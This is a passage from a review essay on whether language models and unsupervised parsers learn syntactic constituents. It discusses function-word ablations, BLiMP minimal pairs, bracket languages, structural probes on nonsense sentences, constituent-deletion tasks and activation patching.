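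Moving function words off phrase boundaries lowers the parsing score by 3.0 points, although it displaces 55% of them and changes over 99% of sentences. Shuffling their identities lowers it by 5.7 points, even though they stay at the boundaries. So the link between a particular function word and a particular kind of phrase affects these models' parsing more than position does. Yang and colleagues suggest that function words mainly help a learner identify the kind of phrase, and that the learner can partly recover the boundaries from other patterns in the text.

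This result doesn't carry over directly to parsing scores, because unlabelled F1 ignores what kind of phrase a span is. A parser gets full credit for bracketing "in the garden" even if it hasn't identified it as a prepositional phrase. Boundary position could have the largest effect on trees, although it had one of the smaller effects on minimal pairs.

The researchers also removed function words at test time only. The model trained on ordinary English lost more accuracy than any model trained on altered text, which is good evidence that it uses function words when it processes a sentence, not just during training.

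### The missing experiment on text-only trees

Yang and colleagues measured grammatical judgements and did not extract trees. A short search of preprints found no study that removes or scrambles function words and then scores the trees of models trained only on text. Nonsense-word tests instead keep the function words and replace the nouns and verbs.

Shuffling the identities of function words would keep the gold trees valid, because no word moves, but a learner could still find phrase boundaries by treating all 116 words as a single class that opens phrases. Deleting the words would remove this cue but shorten the sentences, which changes every baseline, so the fair comparison would be with right-branching trees over the shortened sentences. If a parser kept its lead over that baseline after the deletion, function words could not be the main source of its score.

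Punctuation offers partial evidence, because commas and full stops also mark phrase boundaries. Kim, Dyer and Rush say it is usually a strong signal of constituent boundaries. URNNG's lead over right-branching trees depended entirely on punctuation. The compound PCFG's lead did not, because that grammar learned from text without punctuation.

### How much of a score comes from noun phrases

If parsers relied mainly on cues like determiners, noun phrases should account for much of their scores. A binary parser always proposes the same number of spans for a given test set, so its corpus-level F1 is proportional to the number of gold constituents it finds. The noun phrase share of the score is therefore the share of those found constituents that are noun phrases.

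Yamaki and colleagues count 35,120 gold constituents in the English test set, of which 14,346 (41%) are noun phrases. Their holographic grammar finds 84.0% of the noun phrases and, judging by its recall at each length, about 26,100 constituents in all. Noun phrases make up 46% of the constituents it finds, or roughly 30 points of its score of 65. The same calculation for the compound PCFG gives about 46%.

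With noun phrases alone, the holographic grammar would score below right-branching trees, which score 39.5. The lexical-cue explanation therefore needs a second factor, such as the right-branching default in the determiner rule. The next table compares the grammar with right-branching trees by phrase type. The last column is the difference in recall times the number of gold constituents.

| Phrase type | Gold constituents | Right-branching recall | Holographic recall | Difference in constituents found |
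|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 14,346 | 24% | 84.0% | about +8,600 |
| Verb phrase | 8,107 | 71% | 55.8% | about −1,200 |
| Prepositional phrase | 5,482 | 42% | 82.4% | about +2,200 |
| Subordinate clause | 1,792 | 68% | 69.4% | almost none |

Right-branching trees find about 15,000 constituents in total, so noun phrases account for around three quarters of the grammar's net gain of 11,000. Most of the rest comes from prepositional phrases. Both types typically begin with a function word. Verb phrases often start with a content word, and on these the grammar does worse than right-branching trees, which ignore the words in the sentence. The lexical-cue explanation predicts this pattern.

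The determiner rule itself cannot produce these figures, however, because every span in its trees is either a determiner with the next word or a string that runs to the end of the sentence. It would find the same 42% of prepositional phrases as a right-branching tree, while the grammar finds 82%. To match the grammar, a rule would have to end prepositional phrases in the middle of a sentence, such as after "garden" in "the dog in the garden chased a cat". A longer list of cues might do this for short phrases, for instance by ending the phrase at the first noun.

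Short constituents also matter, since those of two or three words make up 39% of the gold constituents and 47% of the ones the grammar finds. Yamaki and colleagues do not break down noun phrases by length, so the share that comes from short noun phrases is uncertain, but it cannot exceed 46%. The grammar's recall falls steadily with length, from 91.3% for two words to 70.2% for seven to nine words and 25.3% for twenty or more. A few boundary words would not easily explain recall as high as 55.3% on constituents of ten to fourteen words, although right-branching trees also find the ones that end the sentence.

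Noun phrases explain much less of the difference between recent parsers. In Yamaki and colleagues' rerun, SN-PCFG finds 85.0% of noun phrases, one point more than the holographic grammar, but scores 5 points lower overall. The holographic grammar's advantage comes from higher recall on prepositional phrases (19 points), subordinate clauses (16) and other clauses (14), and grows with constituent length up to nineteen words. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern for training with paraphrases. Averaged over five kinds of grammar, this training raised recall by 27 points on verb phrases and 23 on subordinate clauses, but by only 2 on prepositional phrases.

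Results are also least stable for verb phrases. SN-PCFG found 80% of them in Chen and colleagues' runs with the standard word-prediction objective, but 50.5% in Yamaki and colleagues' rerun. Determiners and prepositions offer little help in deciding which words belong with a verb, and parsers trained only on words do not yet identify these words reliably.

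## Tree scores set against grammatical judgments

The lexical-cue explanation casts doubt on premise 4, that a match with gold trees requires knowledge of grammar. Researchers can test a model's knowledge of grammar without trees by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair. If parsing scores reflect knowledge of grammar, models with higher scores should also do better on this test.

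### How minimal pairs work

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, give the minimal pair "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim". A model that predicts each word from the words before it scores a sentence of *T* words by adding up log probabilities:

log *p*(*w*₁, …, *w*_T) = Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

The model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total probability. Both sentences begin with "the cats", so only the last two words can affect the comparison. Suppose the model gives "annoy" a probability of 0.0004 and "annoys" 0.0001, and gives "Tim" 0.002 after either verb. The grammatical sentence is then four times as probable. But if "Tim" had a probability of 0.001 after "annoy" and 0.005 after "annoys", the ungrammatical sentence would be more probable, even though the model gave the right verb the higher probability.

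BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar such as subject-verb agreement and reflexive pronouns. A program generated the sentences from templates that linguists wrote. Some are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both members of a pair are equally odd. Individual English speakers agreed with the benchmark's answers 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote of 20 speakers agreed 96.4% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5% and an LSTM 69.8%.

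The test compares two similar sentences because probability depends on what a sentence is about as well as on its grammar. "The ocelots annoy Tim" could be less probable than "the cats annoys Tim" because people rarely write about ocelots. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were unrelated, but within pairs, the models' differences in probability correlated with human judgments.

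### A good parser that judges at chance

Kim, Dyer and Rush measured parsing and grammatical judgment in the same systems. Their judgment test, which predates BLiMP, includes pairs such as "the senators near the assistant are old" and the same sentence with "is". The table shows each parser's best run. In the second group, they trained a recurrent neural network grammar, the kind of network URNNG uses, on the trees each parser had assigned to the training sentences.

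| Model | Perplexity | Correct judgments | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on words alone** | | | |
| Ordinary LSTM | 86.2 | 60.9% | – |
| PRPN | 87.1 | 62.2% | 47.9 |
| ON-LSTM | 87.2 | 61.6% | 50.0 |
| Neural PCFG | 252.6 | 49.2% | 52.6 |
| Compound PCFG | 196.3 | 50.7% | 60.1 |
| **Neural network grammar trained on trees** | | | |
| PRPN's trees | 95.3 | 60.1% | 47.8 |
| ON-LSTM's trees | 95.2 | 61.7% | 50.6 |
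| Neural PCFG's trees | 95.8 | 68.1% | 51.4 |
| Compound PCFG's trees | 89.8 | 70.0% | 58.1 |
| Gold trees, in binary form | 80.6 | 70.4% | 71.9 |

The compound PCFG produces the best trees in the first group, but its grammatical judgments are no better than guessing. A likely reason is that a PCFG generates the subject and the verb phrase separately. To make "are" more probable than "is" after "the senators near the assistant", the grammar would need different symbols for singular and plural noun phrases. A grammar without that distinction can still bracket the sentence perfectly. The compound PCFG's sentence vector helps little, because it adjusts a rule the same way wherever the rule applies and so cannot easily link a particular noun to a particular verb.

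A network trained on the compound PCFG's trees nonetheless got 70.0% of the pairs right, 9 points more than the ordinary LSTM and about the same as the network trained on gold trees. After further training on words alone, both tree-trained networks reached 76.1%. The trees therefore contain information that helps a network learn agreement, although the grammar that produced them cannot use it to make grammatical judgments.

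F1 does not predict which trees will help a network judge grammaticality. ON-LSTM's and the neural PCFG's trees have similar F1 scores (50.0 and 52.6), but the network trained on the neural PCFG's trees scored 6 points higher on the judgments. The gold trees match the treebank far better than the compound PCFG's trees do, yet the network trained on them judged almost no better. These are single runs, and Kim, Dyer and Rush used validation trees to pick the parsers, so small differences between rows mean little.

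### Parsing scores and word prediction

The PCFGs parse well but predict words poorly. In *On the relative impact of categorical and semantic information*, Venant and Suzuki (2025) state more generally that better unsupervised parsers are often worse language models, and vice versa.

The pattern has exceptions. In experiments by Kim, Rush and colleagues, URNNG predicted words slightly better than an ordinary recurrent network (a perplexity of 90.6 against 93.2), and its parses were more accurate than right-branching trees. It got 64.6% of minimal pairs right, against 62.5% for the ordinary network. The two made similar kinds of errors, so the researchers could not tell whether the 2-point gain came from different structure or just from better prediction.

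Kim, Rush and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on fixed trees. Gold trees gave a perplexity of 88.7, right-branching trees 93.3, left-branching trees 100.9 and random trees 113.2. The choice of trees therefore affects prediction, but right-branching trees raised perplexity by less than 5 points over gold trees, although their F1 is about half that of the network trained on gold trees. On a larger corpus of a million sentences, URNNG, which learned its own trees, predicted words slightly better than a network trained on a supervised parser's output (perplexity 71.8 against 72.9), so the trees that best help prediction need not be the treebank's.

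Results for repeated runs of a single system are also mixed. *Depth-bounding is effective* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.39 between how well a PCFG fitted its training text and how well it parsed, so fit accounts for about 15% of the variation in parsing accuracy. The paper calls fit a noisy measure but good enough for a first selection among runs. Chen and colleagues compared trees for individual sentences and found almost no correlation.

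Venant and Suzuki investigated when word prediction should lead to correct trees at all. Their example is a sentence like "the student who questions the professor caused a problem". A linguist would group "the student who questions the professor" as the subject. But a grammar could also have a rule that builds a sentence from "the", a noun, "who", a verb and another sentence, which gives:

(the student who questions (the professor caused a problem))

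This wrongly makes "the professor caused a problem" a unit. If every relative clause in the training text has this form, a grammar with such rules can predict the text perfectly, so training on word prediction does not favor a grammar that finds the right subject. But relative clauses such as "that the professor dislikes" in "the student that the professor dislikes passed the test" can nest inside one another with material on both sides of the inner clause, and a purely right-branching grammar cannot reproduce that pattern exactly.

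To test the idea, they generated artificial French from grammars they had written, with and without nesting of this kind. They also varied whether verbs took plausible subjects and objects, and trained the models on 3,000 to 400,000 sentences. Nesting generally helped parsing more than plausible word choices did, and the two together helped most. Without nesting, the compound PCFG never beat right-branching trees. URNNG was the best language model in every condition. It also parsed as well as the compound PCFG or better, whereas the compound PCFG parses better on English newspaper text.

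In runs of the compound PCFG and URNNG, lower perplexity mostly went with better parsing, especially of noun phrases. The pattern was less clear for the neural PCFG, and most of the systems varied widely between runs. Better prediction therefore doesn't always come with worse parsing. Whether it does depends on how much of the text's structure a model must represent to predict the words.

### Three tree-inducing models and a plain transformer

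Arps and colleagues ran the widest comparison of tree scores with grammatical judgments. They trained three architectures that learn trees as a by-product of predicting words, along with a plain transformer with no parser.

- StructFormer is a transformer with a small parsing network in its middle layers. The parser estimates which word is the head of each word, and the later layers use these estimates to limit what each word can attend to.
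- UDGN estimates heads with a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, and also uses them to restrict attention.
- GPST, whose training loss had to be adjusted to remove a left-branching bias, builds binary constituent trees.

Every English model had about 15 million parameters and learned from about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text chosen to resemble what children and adolescents encounter. The team trained three copies of each tree-inducing architecture with different random seeds.

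StructFormer and UDGN link words to their heads instead of grouping them into constituents, so the team compared their links with those of a supervised parser. StructFormer's three copies chose the same head as the parser for 14% to 26% of words, and UDGN's agreement was similarly low. Both models often chose the next word as the head. GPST's constituent trees matched a supervised parser's reasonably well, but that match was measured by F1, which is not comparable with the share of matching heads.

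The copies of each architecture also disagreed with one another, and unfinished training doesn't seem to be the cause. The trees changed most in the first 20,000 training steps. After 50,000, GPST's trees from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart agreed at an F1 of at least 87. The copies had largely settled on different analyses. Arps and colleagues suggest that either the architectures cause the disagreement or raw English text leaves its structure ambiguous.

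For BLiMP, the team tested the copy of each architecture that predicted words best. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Area of grammar | Plain transformer | StructFormer | UDGN | GPST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 76.3 | 73.5 | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 85.6 | 84.2 | 73.8 | 87.6 |
| Quantifiers | 64.2 | 62.9 | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| Reflexives and what they refer to | 71.1 | 71.5 | 69.8 | 73.5 |
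| Determiner-noun agreement | 93.8 | 91.2 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Limits on moving question words | 60.2 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 50.6 |
| Ellipsis | 80.7 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 59.2 |

Overall, the plain transformer beat all three models that build trees. GPST, one of the three, did better than the transformer in four of the twelve areas and tied in one. GPST's lead on subject-verb agreement was largest when a relative clause separated the subject from the verb (73.7 against 67.0), where knowing the structure ought to help. But it did much worse than the transformer on ellipsis and on agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "that chair", where the two words are usually next to each other.

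Part of GPST's deficit may come from learning to predict the next word, while the other three models learn to fill in blanks. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), a review of small models trained to imitate child language learning, found that models that fill in blanks generally do better on BLiMP. GPT-2 is therefore the fairer comparison for GPST, since it also predicts the next word. It scored about 75% in the review after training on 100 million words. GPST is a few points behind that too, so building trees gave it no overall advantage on English.

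### Bracket languages

Because linguists don't agree on the correct trees for English, Arps and colleagues also trained models on artificial languages made of brackets. Every closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening one, so `( [ ] )` is grammatical and `( [ ) ]` is not. Each grammatical string has one known correct structure, so the usual objection about treebank conventions doesn't apply.

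Three of the languages had 1, 2 and 64 types of bracket. A fourth had two ordinary types and an unspecified type that could pair with either. This imitates English agreement, where "fish" can go with "swims" or "swim". The table shows how well the trees matched the true structure across the three copies. Scores for StructFormer and UDGN are the share of correct links. Scores for GPST are the share of true constituents found, because its binary trees always contain extra groups.

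| Language | StructFormer | UDGN | GPST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bracket type | 3–6% | 8% | 46–50% |
| 2 bracket types | 7–17% | 62–67% | 66–80% |
| 64 bracket types | 8% | 72–84% | 88–89% |
| 2 types plus an unspecified one | 4–8% | 48–78% | 59–68% |

The team built minimal pairs by swapping brackets or changing the type of one. On strings no longer than those in training, every model got close to 100% right in every language, including StructFormer, whose parser spread its estimates so evenly over the possible heads that they contained almost no tree. With one bracket type the result isn't surprising, since a model can check a string without tracking which brackets belong together. It only has to add one for each opening bracket, subtract one for each closing bracket, and check that the total never drops below zero and ends at zero.

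The models differed in accuracy on strings up to twice the training length, and they ranked differently than on English. On the language with the unspecified bracket, GPST did best on every kind of pair, and its accuracy fell least as the altered brackets moved further apart. UDGN beat the plain transformer by 8.8 points on one kind of pair, while StructFormer was only slightly better than the transformer. GPST and UDGN, the two architectures that found the true structure, also did better on longer strings.

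This result is the best evidence in the study that trees help with grammatical judgment, but it may not carry over to English. A bracket language's only rule is nesting, which suits a model that builds nested trees. English grammar also includes facts about individual words, such as which verbs take an object, and a tree-building component doesn't obviously help with those.

### Trees supplied by a parser

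Researchers can also supply the trees instead of having a model infer them. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict both the words of a text and the brackets that a supervised parser had added to mark its phrases.

Among models with 100 million parameters trained on 0.8 billion tokens of BBC news, the one trained on words alone scored 70.8% on BLiMP, and those trained with brackets scored 81.0% to 83.6%. A model trained with the brackets shuffled among the words scored 67.8%. Models given meaningless filler tokens, which add steps of computation, scored at most 72.6%. The gain of at least 10 points therefore came from the structure the brackets mark.

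The gain almost disappeared in the largest experiment, which used models with a billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The words-only model scored 79.7%, the best bracketed model 81.8%, and a model with filler tokens 80.8%. The extra text is a likelier reason than the extra parameters, because models five times the original size still showed a gap of more than 10 points on the BBC text. With enough text, a model learns to make nearly the same judgments without the trees that help a small model.

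The researchers used the parser to prepare the test sentences as well as the training text, so the parser itself may account for some of the gain. The result also doesn't show whether trees as inaccurate as those from unsupervised parsers would help.

### What minimal pairs can miss

A model can solve some minimal pairs without knowing any structure. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, point out that four of BLiMP's six sets on subject-verb agreement put the subject right next to the verb. The other two have another noun in between, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so the rule "agree with the first noun" solves all six sets. The rule would fail on "near the girls, the dog chases a cat", where the first noun is "girls", but the sets contain no such sentences.

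The same researchers trained two five-gram models on speech recorded around children, one using words and the other using parts of speech. On about a third of BLiMP's sets, at least one of these models beat a small neural model trained on the same data. They estimate that about half of the sets cannot show whether a model has learned more than patterns in neighbouring words.

Scores also depend on how researchers compute probabilities. Arps and colleagues scored their plain transformer with two methods of blanking out words. On one set of pairs, which tested verbs that can do without an object, the same trained network got 67.7% right with one method and 49.8% with the other. Comparisons are also skewed when the sentences in a pair have different numbers of tokens. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using only pairs of equal length.

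Researchers can also ask a chat model which sentence is correct, but the wording of the question affects the score. In *Explain-then-Process* (2025), GPT-4o chose correctly on 95.2% of BLiMP pairs when the prompt included an explanation of the relevant grammar rule. On pairs about words like "ever", which mostly need a negative context, the explanation raised its accuracy from 73.3% to 98.7%. The higher score shows that the model can apply a rule it has been given, not that it learned the rule from text.

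Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon ask whether BLiMP scores bear on how children learn grammar. The best small model in their review scored 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, against 88.6% for individual speakers. Children have adult-like syntax by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. But the models were trained on the same text up to ten times, and much of it was not speech. They also report that GPT-2 learned as much from Wikipedia as from child-directed speech, as measured by BLiMP.

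Models did much worse on the constructions central to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. GPT-2 scored 65% on a benchmark of such constructions after training on 10 million words, and it was barely above chance at forming questions at every training size up to 50 million words. The review concludes that results from these models neither refute nor support the argument. BLiMP mostly tests constructions that appear in any large sample of English, so a high score on it cannot show that a model would learn rare ones.

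### What a mismatch shows

A model can judge grammaticality well even if researchers cannot extract trees from it. The plain transformer had the best BLiMP score in Arps and colleagues' comparison without any tree-building component, and StructFormer judged short bracket strings almost perfectly although its parser had learned almost nothing. Counting brackets is enough to judge strings in the one-bracket language. In English, the transformer may rely on word patterns that happen to solve the BLiMP pairs, or it may represent constituents in a form that no tree-extraction method has recovered.

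A system can also match gold trees better than most of its rivals and still judge grammaticality poorly, as the compound PCFG shows. This counts against premise 4 if knowing grammar includes recognizing that "the senators near the assistant are old" is grammatical and that replacing "are" with "is" makes it ungrammatical.

The compound PCFG still seems to have learned something about grammar. A network trained on its trees became much better at agreement, which would be hard to explain if the trees reflected only branching bias or the treebank's conventions. Its trees grouped words in ways that matter for agreement, but the grammar could not track whether a group was singular or plural. Tree scores measure whether a system finds these groups, while minimal pairs measure whether a model's predictions follow grammatical rules that often depend on them.

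## Whether models encode and use constituents

Grammatical judgments don't reveal whether a model represents constituents or relies on patterns in neighbouring words. To find out, researchers examine the vectors inside language models and sometimes change them. Their results support claims of different strengths:

- **Readable:** a small trained model can recover a sentence's tree from the language model's internal vectors.
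- **Encoded:** the language model learned that structure from its training text. The small model isn't supplying it or guessing it from individual words.
- **Used:** changing the structure inside the language model changes its output.

### The structural probe

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property, such as part of speech, from another model's internal vectors. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to look for trees. It works with dependency trees, which link each word to its head instead of grouping words into phrases. In "the dog chased a cat", "dog" and "cat" link to "chased", and each determiner links to its noun. The tree distance between two words is the number of links between them:

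| | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **dog** | | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **chased** | | | 2 | 1 |
| **a** | | | | 1 |

"Dog" and "cat" are three places apart in the sentence but only two links apart in the tree. The probe tries to reproduce the tree distances with this formula:

*d*(*u*, *v*) = ‖*B*(*h_u* − *h_v*)‖²

Here *h_u* and *h_v* are the vectors for words *u* and *v* at one layer of the language model. Training adjusts the matrix *B* to bring *d* as close as possible to the distances in a treebank.

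Squared distance can match the distances between words in any tree exactly. Suppose each of the four links in the example has its own direction, at right angles to the others. If "chased" is at (0, 0, 0, 0), then "dog" is at (1, 0, 0, 0), "the" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "cat" at (0, 0, 1, 0) and "a" at (0, 0, 1, 1). The squared distance between "the" and "a" is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, as in the table. If the probe succeeds, the model's vectors contain an arrangement close to this one.

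Dependency trees also contain constituents. In "the dog chased a cat", "dog" and its dependents make up "the dog". But "dog" and "cat" both depend on "chased", so the tree doesn't mark "chased a cat" as a unit. A successful structural probe is therefore better evidence about noun phrases than about verb phrases, which parsers trained only on words identify less accurately.

The main objection to probes is that they train on gold trees, so the probe itself might learn to parse. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, describe this as a standard concern about any probe with enough capacity. Their own probe uses a matrix, *B*, to map each word vector to 64 numbers. For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, *B* has about 262,000 adjustable values. If the vectors identify the words, that is plenty for the probe to learn that "the" usually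 links to the next noun.

Researchers answer the objection by training the same probe on an untrained network. The earlier XLNet experiment did this for constituents, and about 24 points of the score came from pretraining. But pretraining also teaches a model what words mean, and a probe can use meaning instead of syntax. It could link "dog" to "chased" because dogs often chase things, without any information about where the subject of a sentence goes.

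### Probing sentences made of invented words

Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes on sentences whose content words mean nothing. They called these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. For example, "the dog chased a cat" would become something like "the florp glinned a drabe".

They took English-looking invented words from an existing database and added regular endings using hand-written rules, which gave 1,361 word types. They then replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank, a collection of annotated web text, with invented words of the same grammatical type. They left the function words and the gold trees unchanged.

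The researchers trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The structural probe learns to predict the distances between words in the syntax tree, and they scored it by how well its predictions correlated with the true distances. The perceptron probe learns distances that give the right tree when each word is joined to its nearest neighbours, and they scored it by the percentage of correct links.

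All the scores were lower on the invented words. The perceptron probe's score dropped by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but on BERT it was still 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combined ordinary word vectors with each word's position.

The structural probe's results were weaker. The baseline was a "majority" tree, which uses the links that occur most often in training sentences of the same length and ignores the words. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 in correlation, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking every word to the next one.

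These results show that the probes relied partly on the meanings of words. They do not show how much syntax the models lack, and Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about that. The probes were trained only on ordinary words, so the fall in performance may reflect what the probes learned rather than what the models encode. Training probes on invented words as well would separate the two explanations, but the researchers didn't have enough invented words.

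The majority tree is a baseline here, as right-branching trees are in parsing. BERT and RoBERTa beat it even on invented words, so a fixed tree shape can't fully explain their scores, though it could explain GPT-2's score on the structural probe. The experiment doesn't rule out lexical cues, because it removes only those in content words. It leaves "the", "of" and endings such as "-ing", which a parser could use to find most noun phrases.

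Even a perfect score would have been limited evidence, because these probes predict links between words without direction or labels. A five-word sentence has only 125 such trees, compared with more than a billion when each link also has a direction and one of the 36 labels in the treebank's annotation scheme.

### Nonsense sentences in five languages

An invented word can also be a poor test because it may make the sentence ungrammatical, or the model may have learned nothing about the word. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) instead uses real words in nonsensical combinations. It replaces each content word with another from elsewhere in the treebank that has the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents, so a verb with a subject and an object is replaced only by a verb that also takes both. Rules for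 each language then correct details such as the choice between "a" and "an".

Trained native speakers rated 78% of a sample of the English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method that matched only part of speech and inflection. The figures were 73% and 10% for German and 87% and 0% for French, although the French sample had only 30 sentences and one rater.

The team trained a probe that predicts the direction and label of each link. They applied it to the multilingual models mBERT, which fills in blanks, and mGPT, which predicts the next word. The table gives the percentage of words for which the probe found the right head, and how much that percentage drops on nonsense sentences.

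| Language | mBERT, ordinary text | Drop | mGPT, ordinary text | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

The probes keep most of their accuracy in every language. The drops are much smaller than the 15.4 points that Maudslay and Cotterell reported, but the two studies used different probes, models and scores, so the difference is hard to interpret. Arps and colleagues also built nonsense sentences by matching part of speech alone, and the probes did worse on those. Some of the drop in experiments like these therefore comes from how researchers build the sentences.

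The larger drops for mGPT probably occur because it reads left to right. When a word's head comes later in the sentence, mGPT has to represent the word before processing the head, and nonsense words provide little information for predicting the head.

These results are better evidence that models encode syntax, because they include checks on the probe. The researchers trained the same probe on randomised copies of mBERT and on word vectors that contain no information about context. The trained models scored at least 15.9 points higher when a word counted as correct only if both its head and its label were right. A randomised network still distinguishes word positions, so a probe could learn the usual shape of a tree from it. Branching bias is therefore unlikely to explain the scores. Lexical cues might still explain them, since the function words and inflections are unchanged.

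The researchers add that their probe learns from annotated trees and may not recover the generalisations the model itself has learned. Neither experiment shows that the models use the structure.

### Deleting words from a single example

One way to study whether models use constituents is to give them a task in which constituents would help, without mentioning constituents. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) told people and ChatGPT that a man named John has an unusual way of speaking and turns "She had an idea" into "she had". They then asked what John would say for "We put some orders together".

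The instructions don't mention deletion, and the single example is consistent with many rules. For the sentence "We put some orders together", the answer "We put together" deletes the constituent "some orders", while "We put some" deletes "orders together", which isn't a constituent. The task also produces ungrammatical sentences, so a language model can't solve it simply by producing likely text.

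The test sentences were 4 to 15 words long and came from the Penn Treebank and a Chinese treebank. In the main experiment, the example always showed the deletion of a noun phrase inside a verb phrase. Thirty native speakers of each language did 24 tests each, and ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 model) did 7,200 per language. Both the speakers and ChatGPT deleted complete constituents significantly more often than chance.

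Chance performance in this task is well above zero. A ten-word sentence contains 45 strings of two or more words, and a binary tree makes 9 of them constituents, so random choices would hit a constituent 20% of the time. The researchers estimated chance by deleting random strings from the real test sentences.

They also wrote 60 sentences in each language with matching structure and word order. The table shows how often the deleted string was a constituent.

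| Language | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 87% |
| Chinese | 97% | 43% |

ChatGPT's result in Chinese is above chance but less than half the human figure, so the model behaves like humans only in English. In a second experiment, where the example could delete any constituent, the researchers also tested GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 and got results broadly similar to ChatGPT's.

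For comparison, the researchers trained an LSTM on the deletion task. It had pretrained word vectors and information about word positions but had never learned to predict text. After one example, it deleted constituents no more often than chance. After about 50 examples, it matched people and ChatGPT. When the examples could delete any constituent, it reached the human level after only about 10 in English, but it never reached that level in Chinese, even after 700.

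The LSTM's failure shows that one example isn't enough for a learner that knows nothing else about the language to find the rule. It doesn't show that ChatGPT uses trees, because ChatGPT could have picked up lexical cues from the vast amount of text it was trained on. The LSTM's later success suggests that a learner can reach ChatGPT's rate in English with word vectors and positions.

The study also included noun phrases inside prepositional phrases, such as "for the future", where a participant could delete either "the future" or the whole phrase. In English, both people and ChatGPT favoured rules that delete the whole prepositional phrase, the larger unit directly under the verb, while in Chinese they favoured deleting the noun phrase. A rule based only on finding a determiner and a noun would always delete "the future". The English results therefore make it unlikely that participants used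 this simplest lexical cue, though a longer list of cues that includes prepositions could still produce the same answers.

The sentences with ambiguous attachments are a harder test, because function words don't show which attachment is correct. In "The guy caught the rat with a scar", the string "the rat with a scar" is a constituent, but the corresponding string is not a constituent when "trap" replaces "scar". ChatGPT deleted the string slightly more often when it was not a constituent. Native speakers showed no significant difference, while proficient second-language speakers deleted it more often when it was a constituent.

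Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT relies on syntax more than on plausible meaning. Lexical cues would explain its answers equally well, because the answers did not change with the difference in structure between the two sentences. Native speakers also ignored the difference, so the task may not prompt people to work out the meaning.

The researchers also rebuilt trees from the deletions. They paired one sentence with many examples, counted which strings were deleted, and chose the binary tree that contained the largest share of the deletions. Suppose that for "John found the cat", 53% of the deletions are "the cat", 44% are "found the cat" and 3% are "John found". The tree (John (found (the cat))) contains 97% of them, while ((John found) (the cat)) contains 56%. On real sentences, the best trees contained about 80% of the deletions, for people and for ChatGPT. These trees matched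 the treebank's better than trees built from random deletions did.

The rebuilt trees were more right-branching in English than in Chinese, as the treebanks' trees are, which is evidence against a fixed branching preference. But a system that had learned only the general branching direction of each language would show the same difference, and random deletions are an easier baseline to beat than right-branching trees. The experiment therefore makes branching bias a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, and lexical cues could also explain the results.

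A revised version of the study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 10 September 2025. Its abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*, reports 372 participants, up from 338 in the 2024 preprint, and the same main finding.

### Changing one verb inside thirteen models

An intervention can show which internal information produced an answer, which behaviour alone can't, because the researcher changes one piece of information and leaves the rest alone. In activation patching, the researcher runs a model on one sentence, saves the vector for a particular word, and inserts it at the matching place while the model processes another sentence. Any change that follows must come from that vector.

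Chen and Chin used patching in a May 2026 study of clause structure. They tested 13 models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their sentences came in sets of three:

- **Bare**, where the smaller clause has neither tense nor "to": "What did she see him eat?"
- **Infinitival**, where "to" comes before the lower verb: "What did she expect him to eat?"
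- **Finite**, where the lower verb is in the past tense: "What did she think he ate?"

The subject and verb of the smaller clause ("him" and "eat", or "he" and "ate") are one link apart in all three dependency trees. A structural probe that recovered only these trees would place the two words equally far apart in all three sentences. In most layers of all 13 models, however, the probe placed them closer together in the finite sentence than in the bare one, and further apart in the infinitival one. The differences were about 0.1 to 0.3, compared with typical distances of 2 to 3.

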